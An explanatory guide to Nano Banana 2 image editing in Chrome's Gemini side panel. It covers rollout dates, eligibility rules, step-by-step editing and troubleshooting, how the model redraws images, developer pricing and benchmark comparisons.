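# Nano Banana 2 in Google Chrome: editing web images in the browser, and the March 2026 expansion

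## What Google added to Chrome, and who can use it

Nano Banana 2 is a Google model, released in February 2026, that creates and edits images from written instructions. On 11 March 2026 Google announced that it had built the model into its Chrome browser. Users can now ask for an altered copy of a photograph on a web page without first saving the file or opening another site. In the same announcement, Google extended Chrome's AI assistant to Canada, India and New Zealand, the first countries outside the United States to get it.

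Google uses the name Gemini for both its family of general AI models and the assistant that runs on them. The Gemini app is that assistant as a stand-alone service, with its own website and phone app. Gemini in Chrome is the assistant inside the browser. It usually opens in a side panel, where the user types requests (prompts) and sees the results next to the web page. According to Google's *Meet Gemini in Chrome*, a person who opens the Gemini website in an ordinary Chrome tab cannot share the content of other pages with it, while Gemini in Chrome reads the current tab by default. On a computer, the user can share up to ten open tabs with Gemini in Chrome.

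Nano Banana was originally the name of one image model and now refers to a family. *Nano Banana*, a product page from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, describes the family as image generation and editing models built on Gemini. It includes the original Nano Banana, a Pro version and Nano Banana 2, whose formal name is Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Google often uses "Nano Banana" on its pages for whichever model is current, which makes it hard to tell from a page what arrived when.

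### The releases in order

Google presented Gemini for Chrome on Mac and Windows at its developer conference in May 2025, Shaik (2025) reported at the time in *Galaxy Books users can now use Google Chrome with Gemini*. It launched on those computers in the US in September 2025, and the iPhone version followed in December, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini in Chrome is Coming to India, New Zealand and Canada*.

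Google added image editing to Chrome on 28 January 2026, the date of Android Authority's *Gemini finds a new home in Chrome* (2026), when it introduced the side panel with Nano Banana in it. Google's *The new era of browsing* announced the feature for all users of Gemini in Chrome on macOS, Windows and Chromebook Plus (a better-equipped class of laptops running Google's ChromeOS). It suggested using the feature to redesign a living room or turn research data into an infographic. Gemini in Chrome was then open only to people in the United States.

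On 26 February, Google began replacing the earlier model in the Gemini app with Nano Banana 2. In March, D'Silva (2026) wrote in *Expanding Chrome’s AI experiences to India, New Zealand and Canada* that Google had "built Nano Banana 2 directly into Chrome". The post described the feature in nearly the same terms as the January announcement: the user types a prompt in the side panel, and the model transforms the image without an upload or a new tab. The example was again furniture in a room.

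Americans had been able to edit web images in Chrome for six weeks before the March announcement, which is often taken as the start. In March they got a newer model in the same panel. The whole assistant was new to people in Canada, India and New Zealand, and Li's *Gemini in Chrome gets first international expansion* identified this as its first move abroad. D'Silva gave no separate date for the change of model in the United States. Google releases Chrome features in stages, so not everyone in the new countries got the assistant on the day of the announcement. Google had started the rollout to organisations that use Workspace, its paid office suite, on 10 March and warned that it could take more than 15 days.

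### Where the picture is made

"Built directly into Chrome" refers to the tools for reaching the model: a panel, a menu item, and a way to send it the picture on the page. The model itself almost certainly runs on Google's servers, not on the user's computer.

The image model probably runs on Google's servers rather than on the user's computer, though Google does not state this outright on its help page for editing web images. Google treats the results as images generated "with Gemini Apps", its collective name for the online assistant, and applies the same terms of service. It requires a current version of Chrome and a signed-in user, but sets no minimum for disk space, memory or graphics hardware, which would be odd if the computer had to run a large image model. The same model is also available on the Gemini website to people using Safari or Firefox.

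The word "Nano" also causes confusion. Chrome downloads a small AI model called Gemini Nano to some computers, but that model does other jobs. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, a document for web developers, describes how the browser fetches Gemini Nano and checks for new versions at startup. In May 2026 some users noticed the file because of its size. beSpacific's *Chrome’s AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026), quoting The Verge, listed its uses as scam detection, writing assistance, autofill and suggestions, with no mention of image generation. Google's product page *Help right where you need it* uses both names, Nano Banana for images and Gemini Nano for spotting scams.

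Nano Banana edits images on a server, so it works even on a laptop with a full disk. Chrome's on-device models do need storage. By August Google was advising about 20 gigabytes of free space to download them, although they take up roughly 4 gigabytes once installed, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). Switching off on-device AI in Chrome's settings should not affect image editing. However, each edit requires an internet connection, and the picture has to leave the computer.

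### The conditions, in March and now

The table lists the conditions for editing an image from a web page in Chrome. The right-hand column is based on Google's help pages from July and August 2026 and the launches on Android phones up to October.

| Condition | March 2026 | Latest rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | United States, Canada, India, New Zealand | More than 180 countries and territories on computers; none in the European Union |
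| Device language | About 50 languages on computers | 51 languages on computers; English only for the Android version in India |
| Device | Windows, Mac or Chromebook Plus | The same, plus Android phones in the United States and India |
| Sign-in | Signed in to Chrome, outside Incognito mode | Unchanged |
| Age | 18 or over | 18 or over to edit; 13 or over (or the local minimum) to generate |
| Account | Personal | Personal |

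Basic image editing is free for anyone with a Google account, according to Chrome Story's *How to Edit Photos with Nano Banana in Chrome’s Sidebar* (2026). The paid subscriptions mentioned in articles about Gemini in Chrome mostly concern auto browse, a separate function that carries out tasks on websites for the user.

The country requirement has changed the most. Google added much of Latin America, the Middle East and Africa in June, and the United Kingdom in July. Starry Hope's *Gemini on Chromebook Plus Handles Research and Drafting but Still Needs Polish* found no EU member on Google's list in September. Access appears to depend on the user's current location, since Google advises people who have just travelled to restart the browser so that it can update their location.

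Among Chromebooks, only Chromebook Plus models qualify. An ordinary Chromebook does not, however capable its hardware, according to Starry Hope. Linux computers are not supported either.

Google has lowered the age limit for Gemini in Chrome, but only adults can use it to edit images. The Tech Outlook's *Gemini in Chrome expands to India, New Zealand and Canada* reported that the March release was limited to signed-in users aged 18 and over, and in June Google still required that age for the whole assistant. By August it had admitted some teenagers, in a shorter list of countries and without voice conversations or auto browse. Parents who supervise a child's account can turn the assistant off. Teenagers with access to the panel can generate new images but can't edit existing ones. Google had already set the same rule for the model in the Gemini app on 31 March, in an update to its *Introducing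 Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app* (2026).

### What language support covers

The March announcement added eight Indian languages for users in India, which Business Today (2026) listed as Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Tamil. Google's list still did not include Punjabi, Urdu or Odia in August.

Google's figure of "more than 50" additional languages is slightly overstated. The full list, which Li published, has 54 entries, but it includes two versions each of English (British and American), Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, so it covers 50 languages. Google has since added Zulu, on ChromeOS only.

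Gemini in Chrome works on devices set to any supported language, but only in supported countries. German, Swedish and Polish are supported languages, but Germany, Sweden and Poland are not supported countries. For example, a German speaker can use the assistant in German in Toronto but cannot use it at all in Berlin.

The assistant's support for a language also doesn't guarantee that the image model will spell words in that language correctly. If someone asks in Tamil for a shop sign with a Tamil slogan, the assistant may interpret the request correctly while the image model misspells the slogan. When Google launched Nano Banana 2, it advertised legible text and the translation of text within images, but it didn't name the languages or scripts for which this holds. The March list covers the languages the assistant supports, so it doesn't show which ones the image model can write accurately.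 It's worth having someone who reads Gujarati or Malayalam check any lettering in those languages before publishing the picture.

### iPhones and Android phones

D'Silva's post is the main reason to think that image editing works in Chrome on an iPhone. In it, D'Silva promised "these features" on desktop and iOS in the three new countries, then described features that included Nano Banana 2. The British announcement is also ambiguous about whether iPhone users get image editing. Dsilva (2026), in *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K*, listed image editing among the desktop features and said the rollout would reach iOS a month later.

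More specific documents, however, suggest that iPhone owners got the assistant in March without the image editor. Google's instructions for editing web images are for a computer, and they begin with a right click. Chrome Story's August guide to the feature names Windows, macOS and Chromebook Plus. Engadget's *Google's Gemini AI comes to Chrome on iPhone and iPad*, from the US launch, lists summaries, frequently asked questions, explanations, quizzes, recipe changes and comparisons. Seven months later, Chrome Story's *How to Use Gemini in Chrome for iPhone and iPad* (2026) still described an assistant that summarises a page and answers questions about it. This isn't proof, since lists of examples can leave things out, but it would be strange for every account of the phone version to omit a feature that Google promotes so heavily on computers. Nothing Google has published since March shows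 that it has added the editor to the iPhone version.

In March, Chrome for Android did not yet have Gemini built in, so Android users, including those in India, could not use Nano Banana 2 in the browser. They could hold down the power button to open the general Gemini assistant over Chrome or any other app, which Google described as a way to ask about what was on the screen.

In May, Google said in *Bringing the best of Gemini in Chrome to Android* that the built-in version would include image editing from the start. Its example was a flat hunter who asks to see an empty room from a listing with furniture added. The first US phones got the built-in version at the end of June. They needed Android 12 or later, at least 4 gigabytes of memory and US English as the device language, according to Chrome Story's *Gemini in Chrome for Android* (2026). On 18 August, Dsilva (2026) announced in *Tap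 into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* that it was available to all Android users in the United States.

India followed on 7 October. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India*, reported that the Android version there is free and can generate and customise images with Nano Banana, but only on phones set to US or UK English. It therefore does not support the eight Indian languages in the March announcement, so someone who uses Hindi on both devices can edit a web image on a laptop but not on a phone.

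### Work and school accounts

Google's statements about work accounts appear to conflict. *Gemini in Chrome expands to more countries and languages* (2026), Google's notice of 13 March to Workspace administrators, announced that the assistant was available on all Workspace plans and included the ability to "create images directly in the browser" among its uses. By April, Google's *Edit images from the web in Gemini in Chrome* excluded, "for now", anyone signed in to a work or school account. The exclusion was still there in July.

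Both can be true if creating and editing images are separate permissions, and there is some evidence that they are. Neowin's *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Chromebook Plus devices* took image creation, in a similar list of functions, to mean making pictures from simple text prompts. Google also separates generating from editing in its age rule. So an employee whose organisation allows Gemini in Chrome can probably type a description into the panel and get a new picture, but cannot alter a photograph from a web page. Google's help page is explicit about the editing restriction. The ability to create pictures is inferred from a single line in the notice, so an employer who wants to rely on it should try it on one account first.

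Google told administrators that the assistant is on by default unless they have already disabled Gemini, but it tells users that an administrator must enable it. Either way, access depends on the organisation's setting. A person with both an organisation account and a personal account has to use the personal one to edit web images.

### What to check when the button is missing

Two different things can be missing: the "Ask Gemini" button at the top of the browser, which opens the assistant, or the "Create image with Gemini" entry in the menu that appears on right-clicking a picture. If the button is missing on a computer, the checks in Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* are worth doing in roughly this order, the quickest first:

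1. See whether the button is only hidden. Right-click the top of the browser and choose "Pin Gemini", or open Settings, then "AI innovations", then "Gemini in Chrome", and turn on the option to show Gemini at the top of the browser.
2. Leave Incognito mode and sign in to Chrome. An adult whose account does not show an eligible age may have to verify it.
3. Update Chrome, and check that the device itself is set to a supported language.
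4. Turn off any VPN, since it can make the computer appear to be in another country. After a trip abroad, restart the browser.
5. On a managed computer, ask the administrator whether the organisation has disabled the assistant. Chrome may also restrict it inside a virtual machine.
6. As a last resort, reset Chrome's flags (its experimental settings) and restart.

If all of that is in order, the rollout may not have reached the account yet. Google advises trying again after the next Chrome update.

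If the assistant opens but the menu entry is missing, trying a different picture may help, because Google warns that the entry does not appear for protected images or unsupported image types. If it is missing for every picture, you may still need to open the assistant once and accept its opt-in screen. Otherwise, the account may be the cause, since editing is unavailable to work and school accounts and to users under 18, even where the rest of Gemini in Chrome works normally.

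## Editing an image on a web page, step by step

On a computer, the user can start an edit by opening the side panel and describing a change to something on the page, or by right-clicking a picture and choosing "Create image with Gemini". The new picture appears in the panel either way, but the two methods differ in how Gemini identifies which picture to change.

### Starting from the side panel

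1. Open the page and scroll until the picture is in view.
2. Click "Ask Gemini" at the top right of the browser. Li lists three other ways in: a keyboard shortcut, the Mac menu bar and the Windows system tray.
3. Check that the tab has a glowing underline, the sign that Gemini is using the page.
4. Type the change, for example "Generate an image of this room with a dark green sofa", and press Enter.
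5. Wait a few seconds for the picture.

Anyone who has turned off default tab sharing in the settings has to click "Add tabs" and pick the page. The panel can stay docked beside the page or float as a separate window.

According to Google, typing @gemini in Chrome's address bar starts a chat on the Gemini website, so the chat has no access to the page. Typing @ in the panel's text box lists the open tabs so the user can share one.

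Google does not make clear whether Chrome sends Gemini the picture file, a screenshot or both by this route. Its help page refers to the "page content" of the shared tab, and its Gemini privacy notice (Google, 2026) mentions "page context and URL from Chrome". Reporters who covered the January launch described something like a view of the screen. Li, in *Gemini in Chrome gets side panel UI, inline Gmail compose, & more*, told readers to share their screen and type what they wanted, and SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that the user types the prompt while the image is displayed in the main window.

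The most detailed account is *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat* by DEJAN, a search-optimisation firm that read the code of Chromium, the open-source project underneath Chrome. According to DEJAN, the browser builds a map of the page, including its headings, paragraphs, buttons and images, and records where each one sits on the screen. It then turns the map into structured text for Gemini. This text can show that there is a photograph at the top left, but it doesn't contain the photograph, so Chrome must send the image itself in some other form. If it sends a screenshot, Gemini gets the picture only at the size shown on the page, so it is worth enlarging a small picture before typing the prompt.

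### Starting from the picture

The right-click route is shorter:

1. Right-click the picture and choose "Create image with Gemini".
2. In the panel, describe the image you want or pick one of the suggestions.

Google doesn't document what this click sends. Chrome presumably attaches the chosen picture to the prompt. It may well send the rest of the page too, since by default it shares the tab where the panel opens. Users can keep the page out by clicking "Show shared tabs" above the text box and removing the tab before sending the prompt.

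Right-clicking is better for an ordinary change to one photograph, especially on a shop's results page or in a gallery, where "the sofa" could mean any of many sofas. The side panel is better when the edit depends on more than the picture, such as making a chart from an article or adding furniture from another tab. It is also the fallback when a picture's right-click menu doesn't include the editing option.

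### Changing, saving and finding the result

Chrome Story confirms in its guide that Gemini makes a new version of the image in the panel and leaves the original on the web page unchanged, although Google's phrase about transforming images "in your current browser window" could suggest otherwise.

You can refine the result by typing another instruction underneath it. Small, single corrections are the easiest to check, such as "make the sofa a shade lighter" followed by "remove the cushion on the left". If the picture has drifted from the original after several rounds, it is usually quicker to return to the untouched photograph and put all the corrections into one new prompt. For an unrelated picture, clicking "Start new chat" keeps Gemini from carrying over earlier instructions.

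To keep the result, you can right-click it in the panel and choose "Save image as…" or "Copy image". The same commands appear when you right-click the original picture on the page, so the pointer needs to be on the edited one. Chrome Story also mentions a Download button. Li reported that, when the feature launched, clicking the generated picture opened it in a new tab, where details are easier to inspect than in the narrow panel.

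Each docked conversation belongs to its tab. In Android Authority's test on shopping pages (*Gemini's new sidebar in Chrome is surprisingly helpful but I found its limits*, 2026), switching tabs also switched the conversation. If an edit seems to have vanished, it is probably still in the tab where it began. Recent chats are also under "More options" at the top of the panel.

### Selecting part of the screen

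In June 2026 Google added "Select from screen" to the panel. According to Android Authority's *Gemini in Chrome is getting yet another version of Circle to Search*, the user clicks "Ask Gemini", clicks the plus sign, chooses "Select from screen", draws a box around the part they want, and types the prompt. The tool requires Chrome 149 or later. Mirchandani (2026), in *Gemini in Chrome can now see exactly what you’re looking at on screen*, describes it as working much like a screenshot program. It attaches the selected part of the current tab to the prompt.

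A user can draw several boxes for one prompt. PiunikaWeb (2026) tried this in Canary, Chrome's experimental version, shortly before the release. Until then, the reviewer had repeatedly had to upload screenshots to the Gemini website because the panel didn't accept them.

Most descriptions of "Select from screen" are about asking questions, such as what a chart means, but there is some evidence that Google also intends selection for image editing. Google's product page shows a user selecting two of the three dogs in a picture and asking for party hats on those two. The demonstration is marked "Coming soon", so it may show a different tool, possibly the "Ask about this" button for text, images or any area of a page. *Chrome Canary tests “Ask About This” button that lets you ask Gemini* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reported on that button in November.

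The June tool probably works for edits too, since it puts a picture into a chat that can edit pictures, though Google hasn't said so. It is worth trying on a picture that has no menu entry. The box should surround the whole photograph, even if only one corner needs to change. If it surrounds only one of three dogs, Gemini gets a picture of that dog alone, and the edited version may well leave out the other two. You can say in the prompt which dog gets the hat.

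### Whole pages and several tabs

The side panel can also make an image from a page's text. At its developer conference in May, Google suggested the prompt "turn this page into an informative infographic", which Thurrott's *Google I/O* quoted. This needs the side panel because it uses the article rather than a single image in it.

Google's prompt leaves the choice of content to Gemini. For a long article, it is better to specify the content, as in "Generate an infographic of the five steps under 'Installation', one panel per step, using the page's own wording." Every number and label in an infographic needs checking against the page, and limiting the content makes this easier.

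People who repeat an edit can save the prompt in Chrome's Skills function and run it again with one click. Google's examples are recipes and shopping, but someone looking for a flat could presumably save one furnishing prompt and use it on each new listing.

It is less clear whether the panel can combine pictures from several tabs. It is good at answering text questions across tabs. In the January test, Android Authority shared four pages of laptops and Gemini correctly picked out the models with AMD processors. Google's picture examples, however, start from a single page. D'Silva wrote of "mixing and matching furniture" but didn't say whether the furniture could come from other tabs.

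If a background tab reaches Gemini mainly as text, as DEJAN's account suggests, the image model may get only the words "green velvet armchair" and draw a different armchair from the one in the shop. Attaching a photograph of the item should avoid this. The panel has had a file upload option under "Add attachments" since September, according to *Google Chrome just gave its Gemini side panel a feature it should've* (Sood, 2026). The article discusses documents rather than photographs, so readers may want to test the option with a picture before planning a project around it.

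It helps to check which tabs the panel lists before sending a prompt that uses several. Android Authority noted at the January launch that Chrome can link tabs opened from the same page into one conversation, so the list may include a page unrelated to the edit.

### Writing the prompt

Google's help page suggests starting with a word such as "draw", "generate" or "create", naming a style, such as photorealistic or watercolour, and describing the subject, what it is doing and the background. These tips are for making a picture from nothing, and the page's sample edits don't follow the first one. They all begin "Reimagine this photo", and cover removing people from a background, making a professional product shot of a handmade mug, removing a small scratch from a child's face, and turning a hand-drawn sketch into a logo.

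"Reimagine" works well for the mug, which needs a new setting, but poorly for the scratched photo, because the grandparent wants the same child with the same expression. A prompt for retouching should specify what must not change: "Generate this photo again without the scratch on the left cheek. Keep the face, hair, clothes and background exactly as they are." Gemini may not follow this perfectly, but without the second sentence, the prompt doesn't specify how much of the photo can change.

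The opening verb also matters because Gemini can answer with text instead of an image, as it did in the same Android Authority test. The reviewer opened a photograph of a living room with some Nanoleaf decorative lights on the wall and asked what the room would look like with far more of them. Gemini replied with a written list of design ideas. When a second prompt asked it to render the image, it gave a similar list. It produced an image after a third prompt told it to use Nano Banana to generate one based on the tab.

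So Gemini identified the subject each time but twice didn't recognize that the user wanted a picture. One person ran this test two days after the feature launched and a month before Nano Banana 2 came out, and Google may have fixed the problem since. Still, it's an easy precaution to start the request with "Generate an image" and not phrase it as a question.

### An example: an armchair in an empty living room

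This example is hypothetical. A letting agent's page has a photograph of an empty living room with white walls, a wooden floor, a window and a fireplace. A shop's page in another tab shows a green velvet armchair. The user wants to see how the chair would look in the room.

The user opens the panel on the agent's page and types: "How would this chair look in here?"

This prompt is likely to go wrong in several ways. It is a question, like the one that produced a list of lighting ideas, so Gemini may reply with advice on velvet instead of an image. The agent's page doesn't show a chair, and the user hasn't shared the shop's tab, so "this chair" refers to nothing. If Gemini does make a picture, it will have to invent an armchair. It may also add a rug, a lamp and some plants, because the user hasn't told it to leave the rest of the room empty.

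For a better attempt, the user saves the shop's photograph of the armchair, choosing one that shows the whole chair from roughly the angle at which it will stand in the room. Back on the agent's page, the user enlarges the photograph of the room, starts a new chat and uploads the chair under "Add attachments". The second prompt is longer:

> Generate a photorealistic image of the empty living room in this tab, with the armchair from the attached photo to the right of the window, turned towards the fireplace. The armchair is 80 cm wide. Keep its colour, shape and legs as they are in the photo. Keep the walls, floor, window, fireplace, daylight and camera position unchanged. Add no other furniture or decoration.

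The tab now supplies the room, and the attachment supplies the chair. The prompt specifies where the chair goes and which parts of both pictures to preserve. "Photorealistic" rules out a sketch or a designer's rendering. The width gives Gemini a hint about scale, but the result can't show whether the chair would really fit. Checking that requires measuring the actual space.

If the upload option isn't there, the user can share the shop's tab through "Add tabs" and replace "the armchair from the attached photo" with "the dark green velvet armchair from the shop's page, with a rounded back, low arms and four tapered oak legs". The description helps in case only the tab's text reaches the image model, and the user can check the result against it.

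If the chair comes out right but stands too close to the fire, the user can fix it with a short follow-up such as "Move the armchair half a metre towards the window. Change nothing else." The user then compares the new version with the agent's photograph, which is still on the page, and saves the edited version from the panel.

### When the edit doesn't work

The table covers failures of procedure, where Gemini makes no picture or works from the wrong one.

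| What happens | Probable cause | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One picture has no "Create image with Gemini" entry | The picture is protected or unsupported | Use the side panel with the picture in view, or "Select from screen" |
| Gemini edits a different picture from the same page | Several pictures were in view and the prompt fitted more than one | Right-click the intended picture, or open it in its own tab first |
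| The new picture has nothing to do with the page | Gemini had no access to the tab | Look for the glowing underline; add the tab; make sure the chat is in the panel and not on the Gemini website |
| Gemini gives written advice and no picture | It took the prompt for a question | Begin with "Generate an image" |
| Gemini says that it can't make the image | The request or the picture may conflict with Google's rules | Reword an innocent request once, then try another picture |
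| The panel freezes or stays blank | A fault in the panel | Right-click the panel and choose "Reload" |

Google doesn't explain what it means by a "protected" image, but the rest of the right-click menu can help show why the Gemini entry is missing. If "Save image as…" is missing too, Chrome probably hasn't recognised a picture at that spot, which can happen when a site covers its photographs with a transparent layer or displays them as page backgrounds. If only the Gemini entry is missing, the problem is specific to Gemini, and a different file type or another copy of the picture may work. For a photograph of your own, the upload option avoids the menu. Getting around a site's protection in these ways doesn't give anyone the right to use the picture.

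Google doesn't list the requests that Gemini will refuse. On its help page, it refers users to the Prohibited Use Policy and warns them not to violate other people's copyright or privacy, so they have to find out by trying. A refusal is easy to confuse with the written advice in the Nanoleaf test because both arrive as text, but users can tell them apart by the wording. After a refusal, asking more firmly for an image is unlikely to help. Users can check whether the requested change or the picture caused the refusal by trying the same request on a plain photograph of their own. Repeating an identical prompt mostly wastes attempts, and Google limits each account's daily edits.

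## How the model makes an edit, and how to judge the result

Google has published only some details of how the model turns a prompt into a new picture, but they are enough to explain why an edited photograph can differ from the original in places the user never mentioned.

### From prompt to picture

Google built Nano Banana 2 on Gemini 3 Flash, a fast general-purpose model that handles both text and images. In outline, an edit goes like this:

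1. The system converts the prompt and the photograph into tokens, the small units in which the model processes all its material. A text token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and an image token stands for some part of a picture.
2. The model processes all these tokens together, which lets it connect the word "sofa" in the prompt with a particular shape in the photograph.
3. It may "think", which means working through the request in intermediate steps before drawing.
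4. It may also search the web for facts or reference pictures, which Google calls grounding.
5. It produces a new set of image tokens, and a rendering stage turns them into pixels.

Developers who pay for direct access can adjust the middle steps. *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) describes two levels of thinking: minimal, which is the default, and high, which is meant for complex prompts. It demonstrates grounding with an app that draws the view from a window somewhere in the world, using pictures found on the web and live weather data. Google hasn't said which thinking level Chrome uses, or whether an edit in the side panel can trigger a search.

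Search matters for recent products because the model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026). The model can't accurately depict a lamp released this autumn from its name alone, so giving it a photograph of the lamp is safer than relying on it to find one.

*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the network as a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which only some parts work on each token. It lists the model's size, training data, training methods and rendering model as undisclosed. Without knowing the rendering model, outsiders can't tell whether it builds a picture patch by patch or, like many image generators, all at once from random noise.

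### Why unmentioned details change

Nano Banana 2 edits an image by drawing the whole picture again, with the original as a guide. In ordinary photo-editing software, someone who wants to recolour a sofa selects it, and the program leaves every other pixel alone. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026), which tests the model on repairing degraded photographs, explains that general-purpose editors of this type treat an edit as "conditional generation", meaning that they generate a new picture that should both resemble the original and follow the prompt. If there is a bookshelf behind the sofa, the model redraws that too, and the titles on the spines may change.

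Google's billing gives a rough idea of how much detail the model has to fill in. Google bills a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image at a price equivalent to about 1,120 tokens. If those tokens encode the whole image, each one covers roughly 940 pixels, a square about 30 pixels wide. That would be enough to reproduce a plain wall well, but might not be enough for a line of small print. Google hasn't confirmed that the billed tokens are the ones the model uses to generate the image, so the figure is only an indication.

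Redrawing is a particular problem for old family photographs. If a scratch crosses an eye, the model can't recover the eye and has to draw a likely one, so a restored portrait can look excellent and still have the wrong face. The restoration paper used two sorts of measurement for this reason. Some, such as PSNR and SSIM, compare the result with an undamaged original, while others, such as MUSIQ, rate how good the picture looks on its own.

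Small errors also build up if the user keeps editing the edited version. *Banana100* (2026) had Nano Banana Pro, the more expensive model in the family, replicate images 100 times in succession, and the quality fell along the way. The paper tested Nano Banana 2 on a smaller scale. It also found that automatic quality scores such as BRISQUE and NIQE, which rate a picture without seeing the original, were "deeply flawed" as a guide to the damage. Few people will edit one photograph a hundred times, but the results support going back to the original after a few rounds and checking edits by eye rather than relying on a quality score alone.

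### Sizes and limits

Nano Banana 2 offers developers four image sizes, which for a square image are 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 pixels on each side. The larger three are usually called 1K, 2K and 4K. The model supports 14 aspect ratios, including 4:1, 8:1, 1:4 and 1:8. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reported at launch that it takes four to six seconds per image.

The same article says the model can keep up to five characters (people or figures) and 14 objects consistent across several generated images. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* says a developer can also supply up to 14 input pictures with one prompt, each up to 7 megabytes if uploaded directly. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the model card that consistency between the input picture and the result "is not always perfect", even for characters.

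Google hasn't confirmed any of these figures for Chrome, which may request a smaller picture than the model can make or accept fewer attachments. You can check the size by saving a result and looking at its dimensions in the file's properties. If the longer side is about 1,000 pixels, the picture is fine for a message or a web page but will look soft in a large print. Asking for "4K" in the prompt may only make the picture look crisper, without adding pixels.

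The picture's shape also needs checking. Services that run image models often fit an incoming picture to the nearest of their standard sizes, which can change its scale. *Does AI Understand Imaging?* (2026), which tested Nano Banana 2 and two rivals on imaging tasks, put every input on a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel canvas to avoid this. Chrome users can't control that step. A tall photograph of a hallway might come back slightly cropped or stretched, and a small stretch is hard to see unless the two versions are side by side.

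### What one picture would cost

Basic editing in Chrome is free, but developers have no free tier for this model. Their prices give some idea of what Google is giving away. In its price list from the model's preview period, Google charged $60 per million tokens of image output. The largest picture uses up to 2,520 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, so the calculation is:

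2,520 × $60 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.151

That matches the listed price for a 4K picture. A 2K picture cost 10.1 cents, a 1K picture 6.7 cents and the smallest size 4.5 cents.

The other charges were small. Input tokens cost 50 cents per million, so 10,000 tokens of page text and pictures would add half a cent. Thinking tokens cost $3 per million. Grounding was free for the first 5,000 prompts a month and then cost 1.4 cents per search.

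If Chrome makes 1K pictures, three attempts to get an armchair right would use about 20 cents' worth of image generation at retail prices. A million such pictures would cost a developer $67,000. Google's own costs are presumably lower, but it still spends something on each attempt, which helps explain why it limits the number of edits per day.

### Which edits people preferred

At the model's launch, Raisinghani (2026) described it in *Nano Banana 2* as combining the abilities of Nano Banana Pro with much greater speed. Pro came out in November 2025 and was built on the larger Gemini 3 Pro. The comparisons published at launch mostly support Raisinghani's claim, but Pro still did better on some of the edits that matter to Chrome users.

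Most of these comparisons use Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. People see two pictures that different models made from the same request and choose the better one. A model gains points when its picture wins, and gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. On the usual scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win this share of the comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two models with equal scores have an even chance of winning against each other. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead wins about 76%. Scores can only be compared within one ranking, because each ranking has its own models and voters.

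Google DeepMind had people compare edits of several types. The table shows some of the results from the model card. These scores have margins of error between 7 and 12 points.

| Type of edit | Nano Banana 2 with thinking and search | Nano Banana 2 alone | Nano Banana Pro | Original Nano Banana | GPT-Image 1.5 (OpenAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 1065 | 1047 | 1051 | 913 | 995 |
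| Characters | 1056 | 1049 | 1050 | 952 | 1025 |
| Objects and surroundings | 1029 | 1018 | 1042 | 945 | 976 |
| One to three input pictures | 1037 | 1016 | 1056 | 919 | 1014 |
| Style | 1045 | 1031 | 1045 | 862 | 996 |
| Creative | 1023 | 1031 | 1004 | 976 | 1017 |

Nano Banana 2 is a large improvement on the original Nano Banana. In general editing, people would choose its picture over the original's about 68% of the time, even without thinking and search. It ties with Pro in general editing, but Pro was ahead in editing objects and combining pictures, and putting a shop's armchair into a photograph of a room involves both. With several inputs, Pro led Nano Banana 2 without thinking and search by 40 points, which means people would choose Pro's picture about 56% of the time. Thinking and search roughly halved that lead, so it would be useful to know whether Chrome turns them on.

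They improved the factual accuracy of infographics even more, raising Nano Banana 2's score from 1074 to 1114, slightly above Pro's 1102. Someone who turns an article into a chart in the side panel may get a noticeably better or worse result depending on a setting Google hasn't disclosed.

Google ran these comparisons itself and selected the requests. On two independent leaderboards, the model did slightly worse at editing. At launch it had 1,401 points on Arena.ai, between OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 at 1,407 and Pro at 1,398, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Those gaps are negligible, and Nano Banana 2's score was based on only about 3,000 votes, compared with 50,000 for the OpenAI model. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, it had 1,233 points, behind Pro at 1,250 and GPT Image 1.5 at 1,268. OpenAI's model therefore came out ahead on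 both leaderboards, although it clearly lost to Nano Banana 2 in Google's test. Different requests and settings could explain the discrepancy, and the safest conclusion is that the three models were close.

The rankings in Google's February table are also out of date. By October, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) could include newer models in its comparison of editors, such as GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Qwen-Image-3.0, that aren't in Google's table.

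Votes also measure which picture people prefer. A voter comparing two attractive living rooms may not notice that one of them is now missing a window pane.

### Tests of whether the edit is right

Some researchers have checked edits against a list of requirements instead of asking people which picture they prefer. The results depend heavily on how much knowledge or reasoning the edit requires.

Nano Banana 2 did very well in *MoI-Bench* (2026), a test of image generation and editing on mobile devices. The AI model GPT-4o graded the pictures from 0 to 1 on eight criteria covering instruction following, visual quality and the preservation of details. Nano Banana 2 scored between 0.941 and 0.986. Its highest score was for preserving identity, where its rivals GPT Image 2 and Seedream 5.0 Pro both scored 0.984. For preserving structure, it scored 0.964 against their 0.979. These differences are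 too small to justify choosing one of the three over the others. Lumina-DiMOO-8B, a model that anyone can download, scored between 0.419 and 0.645, so the test separates strong editors from weak ones. However, an automatic grader could miss small changes that matter to a buyer, such as a different handle on a cupboard.

*GRADE* (2026) tested models on edits that require knowledge of an academic subject. Nano Banana 2 fully met the requirements in 39.6% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the original Nano Banana, 16.0% for GPT-Image-1.5 and 46.2% for Pro. Its scores on the three qualities tested were much higher, at 72.6, 86.4 and 95.9 out of 100. Most of its images were largely right, but most also had something wrong with them. Its accuracy ranged from 21.9% to 71.7% across the test's ten categories.

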